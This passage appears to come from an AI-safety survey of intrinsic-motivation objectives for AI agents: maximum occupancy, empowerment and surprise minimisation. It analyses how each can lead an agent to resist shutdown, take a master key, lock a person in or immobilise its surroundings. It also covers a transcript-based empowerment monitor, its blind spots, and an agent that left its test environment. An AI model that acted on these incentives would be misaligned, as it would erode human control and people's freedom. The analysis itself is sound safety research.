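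The same reasoning applies to an off switch. Suppose a robot can move freely between two rooms and also has a button that shuts it down for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives a value of about 10 bits, and the robot presses the button about once in a thousand steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it presses the button about once in $10^{30}$ steps. If the robot can move between eight rooms instead of two, it presses the button only about once in a billion steps, even with $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent of this kind has more reason to resist shutdown as it looks further ahead and as its options increase.

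Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that this result depends on how the researchers model death. Physically, a body that falls apart moves towards higher entropy, so death "ought to be attractive" to an agent that maximises entropy. Death seems unattractive only because the model already separates the agent, with its list of actions, from everything else. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of running out of energy to zero in their calculations. They respond that survival enters their theory implicitly, because a state with only one action leaves no future variety.

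Kiefer's point is strongest when $\beta$ is above zero, because the scattering of a wrecked robot's parts might then count as variety. Most of the experiments by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use $\beta = 0$, where a wrecked robot scores nothing however its parts scatter, because it has no actions to choose between. A robot that somebody has switched off also scores nothing, so the reason to resist shutdown remains.

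### Does the objective restrain the agent?

These agents have a reason to be cautious, so they avoid traps and other irreversible dead ends, as well as narrow passages that don't lead to something wider. But like the optimal agents that Turner and colleagues studied, they protect only their own options. We discuss in a later section whether this caution would extend to protecting living things.

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest viewing such agents as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources. In the io9 interview *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross went further, suggesting that intelligence may arise from the attempt to control all possible futures. On this theory, AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", or confined. An early simulated agent on a pogo stick found a way of bouncing that broke the simulation.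 Wissner-Gross had no general answer when asked whether such a superintelligence would be friendly. He said that cooperation should emerge wherever it opens up more futures than competition, which is a weak guarantee for people who have little to offer the AI.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a competitive example, an Othello program written in 1980. The program improved greatly when Hibbard added a feature that counted its own available moves and subtracted its opponent's. After that, nobody in Hibbard's university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves left. Hibbard concludes that an agent maximising any utility function will try to increase its own options and reduce those of its competitors, because both help it achieve its goals.

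This claim is about options as a means to an end. An agent that values only its own options has no separate reason to reduce another person's options unless that person could take away the agent's.

In the eight-room example, the robot scores 3 bits for taking the master key, more than for any other action, so it takes the key. A maximum occupancy agent chooses partly at random, but this hardly limits its power-seeking. If the arrangement is permanent and $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the key has a value of 30 bits and leaving things alone has a value of 10. A robot of this kind is then about 260,000 times as likely to take the key as to leave things alone.

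The answer can change if the measure covers more than the robot. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure the variety of paths over every moving part of a system, including parts the force doesn't act on. In the maximum occupancy principle, $\beta$ can play a similar role. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that could open or close a fence around a pet that moved at random. With $\beta = 0$, the agent kept the fence open about half the time, and the pet mostly stayed on one side. With $\beta = 1$, it left the fence open nearly all the time, which they describe as a basic form of altruism.

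The table applies this to the eight rooms, assuming the person, like the pet, moves at random among the rooms within reach. Each score is the robot's bits plus $\beta$ times the person's bits.

| The robot's action | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Leave things alone | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| (b) Take the master key | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (c) Give the person a key of their own | 0 | 3 | 6 |
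| (d) Lock everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $\beta$ is below 1, the robot takes the key. At exactly 1, it is indifferent between all its options except locking the doors, and above 1 it gives the person a key. The designers' choice of $\beta$ therefore determines whether the robot takes power or gives it away.

A high $\beta$ rewards unpredictability from any source, not the person's freedom in particular. A person who goes to the same room every morning adds nothing to the score, however many other rooms are open to them, and a roulette wheel with eight slots adds as much as a person wandering at random through all eight rooms. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room of their simulated house noisy, so that actions there had random results, agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time in it. Agents that looked further ahead were less drawn to the room, because they couldn't reliably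 get food there.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, found a related failure in a world with five states. One opening action revealed a hidden fact about how the world worked, and the others led only to observations unrelated to that fact. With equal weights on action and state entropy, every optimal policy chose the informative action only a third of the time, because random noise also added entropy.

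Designers could instead penalise unpredictability by making $\beta$ negative, which Kiefer notes would approximate empowerment. With $\beta = -1$, the robot would still take the key, and if it couldn't get the key, it would rather lock everything than leave the person free to wander.

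## Agents that maximise their own empowerment

An agent that maximises the variety of its futures can gain from random noise as well as from real control. Empowerment avoids this by counting only the differences the agent's own actions can make. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it as a universal measure of control, so that designers wouldn't have to write and adjust a new objective for each task.

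Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, gave three examples of what empowerment should capture: the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. In each case, having more gives the organism more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introduction to the measure, *Empowerment*, add a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. These examples make it plausible that living things seek empowerment, and they also include much of what a power-seeking AI would gather.

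### Variety and reliability

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it by sensing what happens next. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the agent could get through it:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s) = \max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later state and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action. The first entropy is high when the agent's actions can lead to many states that it can tell apart. The second is high when the same action can lead to different results. An agent therefore scores well only when its actions have varied but predictable results.

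The working lift described earlier gives its passenger 3 bits of empowerment, and the broken one gives none. Suppose another lift serves eight rooms in a ring, with a button for each, and is equally likely to go to the chosen room or the next one round. Each press leaves one bit of uncertainty about the destination, so empowerment is 2 bits, the same as for a lift with four reliable buttons. The passenger could get four reliable choices by pressing only every other button.

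Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. A robot that holds the master key and never moves still has 3 bits. An empowerment-maximising agent therefore only has to keep its options, whereas an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle goes on using them. In most experiments, the agent estimates the empowerment it would have after each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

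### Calculating empowerment

If every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach and sense. In the eight-room table, the bracketed figures for the robot are therefore its empowerment.

When actions have random results, researchers can calculate empowerment with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average. For example, suppose a robot has three buttons. The first always leads to room 1, the second always leads to room 2, and the third leads to either room with equal probability. Pressing all three equally often gives 2/3 of a bit of mutual information between button and room. The algorithm then doubles the weights of the first two buttons, keeps the third the same, and rescales all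 three to add up to one. This gives 4/5 of a bit. The next round gives 8/9, and the figure approaches 1 bit as the probability of pressing the third button falls towards zero.

A single action often reveals little about an agent's situation, so most studies consider sequences of $n$ actions and look at the state after the last one. The number of sequences grows very quickly with $n$. An agent with five possible actions has more than 30 billion sequences of 15 actions.

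Most calculations also assume that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead uses a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. This version never gives a lower value for empowerment. If a lift reassigns its buttons at random and then displays the new labels, a passenger who chose a button beforehand has no control over the floor, but one who reads the labels first can still go to any floor.

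The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm becomes too slow for worlds with many states or with continuous quantities such as angles. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) replaced it with an approximation in which neural networks predict a bell curve of possible next states for each action. In a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still. Other methods calculate a variational bound, a value that the true mutual information can't fall below. They train a neural network to match results to actions, and the better it does this, the more information the actions must carry about the results.

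All these methods depend on a correct account of what the agent controls. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) simulated a system that followed an outside schedule. The system scored 1 bit of empowerment when the model wrongly treated the schedule as the system's own choice, and zero when the model was correct.

### What empowerment-maximising agents do

In an early experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent could move around a maze of 100 squares. Within five steps, it could reach 11 squares from the worst-placed square (3.46 bits of empowerment) and 46 from the best-placed one (5.52 bits). An agent that maximises empowerment therefore heads for well-connected places and avoids dead ends.

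Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises its own empowerment avoids death, since a dead agent has no empowerment. Like a maximum occupancy agent, it therefore has a reason to resist shutdown.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested whether such agents would rebuild their surroundings. They put a single agent in a small world of blocks inspired by the video game Minecraft. The agent could move, and could pick up, put down or destroy one block at a time. For each possible action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different locations where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count.

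The results depended on the agent's body. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. One that could fly had no use for blocks, so it dug out the middle of the world and destroyed them. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, since it couldn't have got out of a hole. Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each kind of agent would have in the others' worlds. The climber and the flyer each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's. A second climber could have used the first one's stairs only because it had the same abilities.

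In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. Nearly all agents built a bridge straight away, although nobody had told them to cross. They compared only the states one action ahead, but both picking up a block and then placing it over the lava seemed to increase the number of places they could reach. In a third world, the lava gradually spread. Some agents built an island, others sealed themselves in a cave and dug tunnels, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

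These agents protected themselves, gained access to new areas and rearranged their surroundings for their own use. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to do such things as a means to other goals, but here this behaviour follows directly from the objective. The agents couldn't harm anyone, because nobody else lived in these worlds. But the flying agent's behaviour is still worrying, because it treated everything that didn't add to its mobility as an obstacle.

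The experiment also showed that agents get credit for options they would be unwise to use. The agent that could neither climb nor fly counted underground places as reachable, even though digging down to them would have trapped it. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent could return. Under the ordinary measure, a robot that can sense whether a building is standing gets credit for being able to burn it down, even if it never does.

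### Short horizons and limited sensors

In the eight-room example, the robot has the most empowerment with the master key, so it takes the key. Unlike an agent that seeks varied states, it wouldn't accept being taken to random rooms instead. Random variety doesn't increase empowerment, so empowerment is closer than entropy to what people ordinarily mean by power.

A short horizon could make the robot less likely to take the key. As Klyubin and colleagues note, the measure counts only what the agent's actions can reach within the time limit. If fetching the key and opening a new room takes six steps, a robot that looks five steps ahead sees no benefit in it. But this protection depends on where the key is. The lava bridge also shows that a 15-step horizon and a series of small gains can be enough for an agent to carry out a substantial project.

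A very long horizon can also remove the incentive to seek more power. Over 100 steps, an agent in the 100-square maze can get from any square to any other, so every square scores the same 6.6 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-powerful agents would find no meaningful differences between situations. However, this happens only once the agent can already reach every state it can sense, and losing that ability would still lower its score. For example, a robot with a master key to all eight rooms would gain nothing from a second one, but it would still have a reason to keep the first.

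An agent's empowerment also depends on what it can sense. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in an open grid and compared agents that differed in whether they could push it and whether they could see it. An agent that could do both had the most empowerment near the box, since it could control the box's position as well as its own. An agent that could push the box but not see it had the same empowerment everywhere. When the box was too heavy to push, it was an obstacle, and seeing it made no difference to empowerment.

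Designers could therefore reduce an agent's interest in controlling something by preventing it from sensing how its actions affect that thing. Suppose the robot's only sensor tells it whether or not it is in room 1. It has 1 bit of empowerment with or without the master key, so it gains nothing by taking the key. But a robot that could plan to get both the key and a better sensor could gain 2 bits. Researchers have already used simulated evolution to find sensors that maximise an agent's empowerment, and a capable agent might look for better sensors itself.

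Limiting an agent's sensors gives it less reason to control its surroundings, but it may then damage whatever the sensors leave out without any effect on its score. The block-world agents had information on every block's position, but their objective counted only their own location, so the flying agent had no reason to keep the blocks it destroyed.

### Several agents in one world

Other agents could keep an empowerment-maximising agent in check. According to Salge and colleagues, work by Philippe Capdepuy and others found that whether they do depends heavily on the situation. In some cases one agent could gain empowerment only at another's expense, while in others selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment. In one simulation, the agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction. They had a reason to stay close together, because empty space gave them nothing to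 sense, but not so close that they couldn't move.

People can also reduce an agent's empowerment by being hard to predict. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) found that agents avoided collisions with others whose behaviour they couldn't predict well, only because interacting with them would reduce their own control. The same motive need not produce behaviour that looks considerate in other situations. Suppose a robot in room 1 can stay there or go to room 2, and a person blocks the doorway half the time at random. The robot has about 0.32 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit when the doorway is always clear. It could regain the rest by using another route or by locking the person in a room.

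*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when every agent maximises its own empowerment. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its control. The method repeatedly adjusts the agents' assumed choices until no agent could increase its empowerment by changing its own choices. The agents don't communicate or share a goal.

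In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled the motor of one pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger than the other, its pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright together. Each agent then had fairly high empowerment, but generally less than an agent whose motor was much stronger than the other's.

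The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. Each tended to turn in the same direction as its neighbours, but could also steer. When the agents didn't steer, they all ended up heading the same way, and their average empowerment fell steadily. When they steered to maximise their empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and each agent kept more control over its own heading. No agent dominated the others, but they all had the same abilities.

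Shah and colleagues also had some agents maximise another agent's empowerment instead of their own. With this help, one pendulum stood upright even when its motor was too weak to raise it alone. In a flock of 100, all but one of the agents served a chosen leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved in the opposite direction to the rest, who lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction. So changing whose empowerment counts can reverse who benefits, though it can still leave everyone else worse off. (A later section considers proposals to reward AI systems for empowering people.)

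The pendulum results suggest that sharing a world restrains empowerment-maximising agents mainly when they are about equally strong. None of these experiments gives a reason to expect a much stronger agent to leave a weaker one's options alone, so they offer little reassurance to people dealing with an AI much more capable than they are. However, the evidence comes from simple simulations without laws, contracts or threats of punishment, which might make cooperation worthwhile.

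### Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

Even if empowerment is a risky goal, measuring it might help people notice when an agent is gaining power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from transcripts of what an agent saw and did. It doesn't require knowing the agent's goal or whether the agent succeeded.

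EELMA converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then learns to pick out what the agent saw later from a set of decoys taken from other transcripts, once using only the present observation and once using the agent's action as well. If knowing the action makes the real future easier to identify, the action probably influenced that future. The score is the average improvement from knowing the action. In two text-based games where Song and colleagues could calculate empowerment directly, EELMA's scores had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

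They also tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher empowerment tended to score better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the main difficulty was reasoning about prices. The correlation was only 0.39 when they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, predicted scores even less well.

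The most relevant test for power-seeking involved a login page. The agents had to find a username and password on another page and enter them to use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error.) The difference was clear for passwords, but there were too few invalid usernames to establish whether usernames differed too. The method therefore identified a moment when the agent gained access to much more of the site, although nobody had labelled logins as important.

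Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. Logging in was part of the task, and an employee who unlocks the office in the morning also gains many options. They suggest using the scores for preliminary screening, so someone would still need to check whether the agent was supposed to have the access it gained.

Some of the errors the method makes as a test of ability could be useful for monitoring agents. The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks involving a copy of Reddit, but had fairly high empowerment. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. It seems to have confused the real site with the copy, but people monitoring an agent would still want to know that it had left the test environment. Other errors would just cause false alarms. In a simulated customer-service job for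 a retailer, smaller models invented invalid commands and got a variety of error messages, which the method wrongly counted as control.

A more serious limitation is that EELMA measures the influence of the choices an agent actually makes, not the maximum in Klyubin and colleagues' definition. If an agent could take over a system but hasn't tried, its score doesn't reflect that ability. The score also depends on variation between transcripts. If an agent always does the same thing in a given situation, knowing its action adds no information about what follows, and the true value of the quantity EELMA estimates is zero. EELMA could therefore miss an agent that seized an administrator's account in exactly the same way every time.

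## Agents trained to keep their surroundings predictable

An agent that minimises surprise aims to reduce unpredictability itself, whereas an agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to reduce other people's unpredictability only when it interferes with the agent's control. Berseth, Finn and colleagues developed the best-known version of surprise minimisation, surprise minimising reinforcement learning, in *SMiRL* (2019). They start from the idea that living things survive by holding off disorder, as people do when they build cities with homes, water and heating, largely to shield themselves from cold, storms and hunger. They asked whether an artificial agent would learn anything useful if its only goal was to keep its surroundings familiar.

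Whether this goal is safe depends on how much the world changes when the agent does nothing, even though an agent that avoids novelty seems unlikely to take over anything.

### How the reward works

A SMiRL agent lives through many separate episodes. It starts each one with only the initial state in its memory, and then repeats four steps:

1. It fits a density model, which estimates how likely each state is, to all the states it has seen in this episode.
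2. It chooses an action, based on the current state, the density model and the time.
3. It observes the new state $s_{t+1}$ and receives the reward $r_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$, where $p_{\theta_t}$ is the density model.
4. It adds the new state to its memory.

After each episode, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the rewards to improve the policy. The agent then discards its memory and starts again.

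Suppose a robot is watching a person who has spent two of the last eight steps in each of four rooms. The model gives each room a probability of 1/4, so the reward is −2 bits whichever one the person enters next. If the person then stays in room 1 for eight steps, the probability of room 1 rises to 10/16 and the reward for seeing the person there rises to −0.68 bits. States become familiar through repetition, so a far-sighted agent will accept some surprise now to reach a situation that stays the same later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of building a house, which involves plenty of novelty but makes the weather matter much less afterwards.

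The link to entropy comes from an inequality. If $d_t(s)$ is the true probability that the policy leads to state $s$ at step $t$, then

$$H(s_t) = -\mathbb{E}[\log d_t(s_t)] \;\le\; -\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(s_t)].$$

The right-hand side is the agent's average surprise. It can't be lower than the entropy, because a wrong model makes events more surprising on average than a correct one. For example, if a person is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, the entropy of their location is 2 bits. A model that gives room 1 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each has an average surprise of 2.19 bits. The agent therefore lowers an upper bound on the entropy when it reduces its average surprise.

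Strictly, this holds only for a model fixed in advance. A SMiRL agent refits its model during each episode, so it minimises variety within a single episode. A robot that settled in a different room each episode, and never left it, would soon have almost no surprise, even though an outside observer couldn't predict which room it would choose.

### What the agents learned

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in worlds that become disorderly if the agent does nothing. On a small Tetris board, 4 squares wide and 10 high, the agent learned to clear rows and played almost perfectly, without ever losing. It did as well as an agent rewarded directly for not losing. Heaps of blocks take many different shapes, so keeping the board low also keeps it familiar. Two agents that sought novelty built new patterns of blocks until they lost.

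In other tests, one simulated humanoid robot braced itself at the edge of a cliff, and another stayed on a narrow pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. The novelty-seeking robots jumped off both. In another test, set in a haunted house, enemies chased the agent until it found a safe room behind doors whose positions changed each time. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but much less later.

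The results in the shooting game Doom matter most for safety. In one scenario, the agent could only move left or right, and it learned to dodge fireballs. In another, monsters advanced on the agent, which had a gun with limited ammunition. Agents trained only to minimise surprise learned to shoot enemies, although their reward had no term for enemies, shooting or survival. In the Atari game *Assault*, the agent hid on the left of the screen and was good at shooting down ships. An enemy that keeps moving keeps causing surprise, and shooting it is one way to stop that.

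The agents also had no built-in reason to stay alive. In Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible because a new game would return them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to switch on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, agents learned to lose by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower, so the researchers changed the game to clear the board after a loss instead of ending the episode.

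Agents that maximise empowerment or the variety of their futures have a reason to resist shutdown, but a SMiRL agent may not. Its reward is a log-probability, which is never above zero when there are finitely many states, so each extra step can lower its total reward but never raise it. If the reward stops when somebody switches it off, the agent has an incentive to be switched off. But if the designers keep counting reward after the agent fails, as they did in the modified Tetris, it has to work to keep things in order. Whether it has a reason to resist shutdown therefore depends on a detail of the training set-up that designers could easily choose for other reasons.

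### Calm worlds and unstable worlds

In the 2021 version of their paper, Berseth and colleagues estimated how much an agent could change the entropy of different games. The table compares SMiRL and a novelty-seeking agent with an agent that acts at random. Negative numbers mean less entropy than the random agent produced. The games have different kinds of states, so the numbers are comparable only within each row.

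| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, with advancing monsters | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, with fireballs | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| *Gravitar* (Atari) | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| *Berzerk* (Atari) | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In the first three games, trying to create novelty achieves almost nothing because the games already supply so much, but removing their considerable disorder takes skill. *Berzerk* is the reverse, and SMiRL had no clear advantage in most of the Atari games the researchers examined. The researchers acknowledge that SMiRL relies on disruption, since an agent in a static world could stay in one state.

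*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) compares surprise-minimising and surprise-maximising agents in two simple environments. In a maze where nothing else moved, the surprise-minimising agent stood still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, it chased and caught them, because a butterfly stops moving once caught. The surprise-maximising agent explored the maze and found the exit, but left the butterflies alone.

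Hugessen and colleagues wanted an agent that would do something interesting in both, so they built one that chooses between the two objectives at the start of each episode. It learns which to choose from the feedback signal

$$f = \left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|,$$

where $H_{\text{agent}}$ is the entropy of the states in the agent's episode and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the entropy that a random agent produces. The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris. On a large field it caught more than half of the butterflies. When butterflies were so dense that even a random agent caught many of them, it switched to avoiding them, because that now made the bigger difference.

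The method solves a problem for people who want capable agents, but it removes the one clear restraint in surprise minimisation, which is that the agent leaves a calm world alone. The adaptive agent gets positive feedback for any large change in the world's entropy, whether up or down, which comes close to rewarding influence for its own sake.

### The dark-room problem

The agent that stands still in a maze illustrates an old objection to predictive processing theories, which hold that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting its own experiences. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends the idea to living things in general. The objection is that if animals want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, but they don't. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this objection in the form of a conversation between an information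 theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

Hunger alone doesn't solve the problem, because a person lying in a dark room can predict their growing hunger perfectly well, as Sun and Firestone point out in *The Dark Room Problem*. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, gives a biological version of the objection. A male funnel-web spider can live in his den for many years, well fed by ambushing passing prey. Staying in for one more day will always reduce surprise, but no female will come to him, so a male that only minimised surprise would leave no descendants.

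One answer is that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, $H[S]$, from their entropy given a particular model, $H[S\mid m]$. An animal whose model includes being fed and active would find being shut in a dark room very surprising. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) makes a similar reply to Godfrey-Smith, adding that the relevant model differs between species and individuals. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark call such expectations "optimistic predictions". An animal that confidently predicts normal blood sugar, even in a famine, will reduce its prediction errors by looking for food.

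In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond that this brings desires back under another name, since a prediction is optimistic only if the agent wants it to come true. They also note that people often make predictions and then try to stop them from coming true. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash, whereas an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more.

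In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that an agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long period needs to learn about the world, so it has a reason to leave the room and explore even though this is more surprising at first. Sun and Firestone reply that the theory doesn't specify how long the period is. They also doubt that it explains why a terminally ill person would finally take an exciting trip, since the person would have little time to use what they learned.

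The critics seem right that neither answer explains the full range of human behaviour by surprise minimisation alone. For AI, though, what happens when designers build either answer into an agent matters more than whether the theory describes people.

Designers can easily give an agent optimistic predictions. Berseth and colleagues put pictures of a desired Tetris board into the agent's memory at the start of an episode, and the agent arranged its blocks to match. They also used eight recordings of walking to help a humanoid robot learn to walk with fewer falls. But choosing what goes into the memory means choosing an outcome, and much of the appeal of these objectives was that designers wouldn't have to choose one.

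Long-term planning keeps the objective general, but it also makes the agent more active. An agent that has found its dark room may still have to act to keep it dark. If its objective covers the next thousand years, it has reasons to secure a power supply and keep intruders out, much like Bostrom's superintelligence whose goal concerns only one small volume of space. The episodes in the SMiRL experiments lasted a few hundred steps at most, so they don't show whether an agent would take such measures.

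### Finding what moves and stopping it

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to build an agent that wouldn't hide in a dark room. Their agent sees only part of its surroundings, such as a field where a goat can wander out of view. An agent trained only to make what it sees predictable can look away from the goat. Rhinehart and colleagues instead trained the agent to minimise, over time, the entropy of its beliefs about the whole scene, including the parts out of view.

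If $q_t$ is the agent's belief at step $t$, and $\bar q$ is the average of its beliefs over $T$ steps, then

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(q_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t D(q_t \,\|\, \bar q).$$

The first term is the agent's average uncertainty about the present. The second measures how much its beliefs change over time, where $D$ is the difference between two probability distributions. If there are four pens and the agent has no idea which one the goat is in, the first term is 2 bits and the second is zero. If the goat instead moves between the pens on a strict timetable the agent knows, the first term is zero and the second is 2 bits. The agent can remove the first kind of entropy by gathering information, but to remove the second it has to stop the goat from moving. Rhinehart and colleagues expect such an agent to find the goat and then build a fence around it.

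Rhinehart and colleagues compare this to Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in physics. A container of gas has two compartments with a door between them. A demon that knows where the particles are opens and closes the door so that they all end up on one side. The gas is now more orderly and can do work, such as pushing a piston as it expands. (This doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, because the demon's information processing produces entropy.) The researchers expect their agents to accumulate "the equivalent of potential energy" and so gain control over their environments.

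The comparison is meant informally, but it suggests why an objective about order might lead an agent to gain power. The demon ends up with ordered gas, a resource that would be useful for many other goals. But using it would mean letting the gas expand, which would undo the order, so a demon that cared only about order would want to leave it unused.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested several rewards based on this idea in three simulated worlds, without any task reward:

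- In the first, there was an empty room and a busy room with up to five moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around it, and could freeze a particle permanently by tagging it.
- The second was a Doom scenario in which the agent stood in the middle of a circular arena. It could turn and shoot at approaching monsters.
- In the third, a box bounced around a large room. The agent could freeze the box or trap it against a wall.

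Their main method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), in effect penalises only changes in belief, the second term in the equation. This leaves the agent free to explore places it is uncertain about. In principle, an agent could score well by staying equally uncertain forever, but in the experiments it looked for whatever was moving and stopped it. It froze the particles and the box, and it shot monsters as they appeared while turning steadily in one direction. In several of these worlds, its control was close to that of an expert policy that had extra information.

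Agents with other rewards behaved differently. One rewarded only for gaining information found and watched the moving objects but left them alone. In Doom, it kept the nearest monster in the centre of its view. An agent rewarded for empowerment didn't take control either. Agents trained with SMiRL, applied to what they could see, tended to hide in the empty room while the particles kept moving in the next room.

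Rhinehart and colleagues wanted agents that control their surroundings, so they counted hiding as a failure. Someone worried about power-seeking could prefer the agents that hid or watched, because they did no damage. The agents with a fuller picture of the world did the most to immobilise it, because they could no longer reduce their surprise by looking away.

### When the source of surprise is a person

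The moving things in these experiments were blocks, monsters and particles. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied SMiRL to people, or at least to simulated ones. Their agent set hourly electricity prices for office workers, to encourage them to use less power when it was expensive. Its reward was

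$$r = r_{\text{energy}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{SMiRL}},$$

where the first term rewarded low energy costs and the second rewarded familiar patterns of consumption. Arnold and colleagues note that, in this setting, minimising the agent's surprise is the same as minimising changes in people's energy use from day to day. They see this as a benefit for the workers, who can adjust their habits within a stable system.

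With $\alpha = 0.12$, the agent reached its best performance after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 for an agent without the SMiRL term. Its energy use was also more consistent. Each step represents a day, so even the faster agent needed about 137 simulated years. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the term made no real difference. With $\alpha = 0.25$ or more, the agent did worse than without SMiRL, perhaps because it explored too little.

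The agent got consistent results by getting the workers to concentrate their energy use right at the edge of the expensive period. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same, but attribute this to a cost that their simulation left out. The agent learned to make people more predictable because their behaviour was the part of its environment that varied, though nobody was harmed and prices are a mild form of influence.

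An agent with more influence over its surroundings could go further. In the eight-room example, suppose the robot stands still and can always sense where the person is, while the person wanders at random among the rooms within reach. The remaining entropy is 2 bits if the robot leaves things alone, 0 if it takes the master key, 3 if it gives the person a key and 0 if it locks everything. To minimize entropy, the robot takes the master key or locks everything. Giving the person a key, which would increase their freedom, is its worst option by this measure.

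The two best actions score equally under the objective, and both leave the person stuck in room 1. A robot that expected a door to blow open later would have a reason to prefer the key, since it could then lock the door again. If carrying the key took effort, the robot would do better to lock everything.

Having a routine wouldn't protect the person from a SMiRL robot. Its density model records how often each state occurs but not when, so someone who visits four rooms in a fixed rotation still adds 2 bits of entropy. The robot would have no reason to interfere if the person always stayed in one room or if it couldn't sense them.

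Berseth and colleagues suggest that adding surprise minimisation to a task reward might discourage unusual behaviour that the designer didn't intend. Surprise minimisation would then act more like a limit on another goal. But suppose a robot delivering parcels loses $\alpha$ points at every step for each bit of entropy in the building. It could lose $2\alpha$ fewer points per step by locking the person in. The penalty has no baseline, so it includes variety that existed before the robot arrived, and the robot gains by removing it. A smaller $\alpha$ weakens this incentive but doesn't reverse it.

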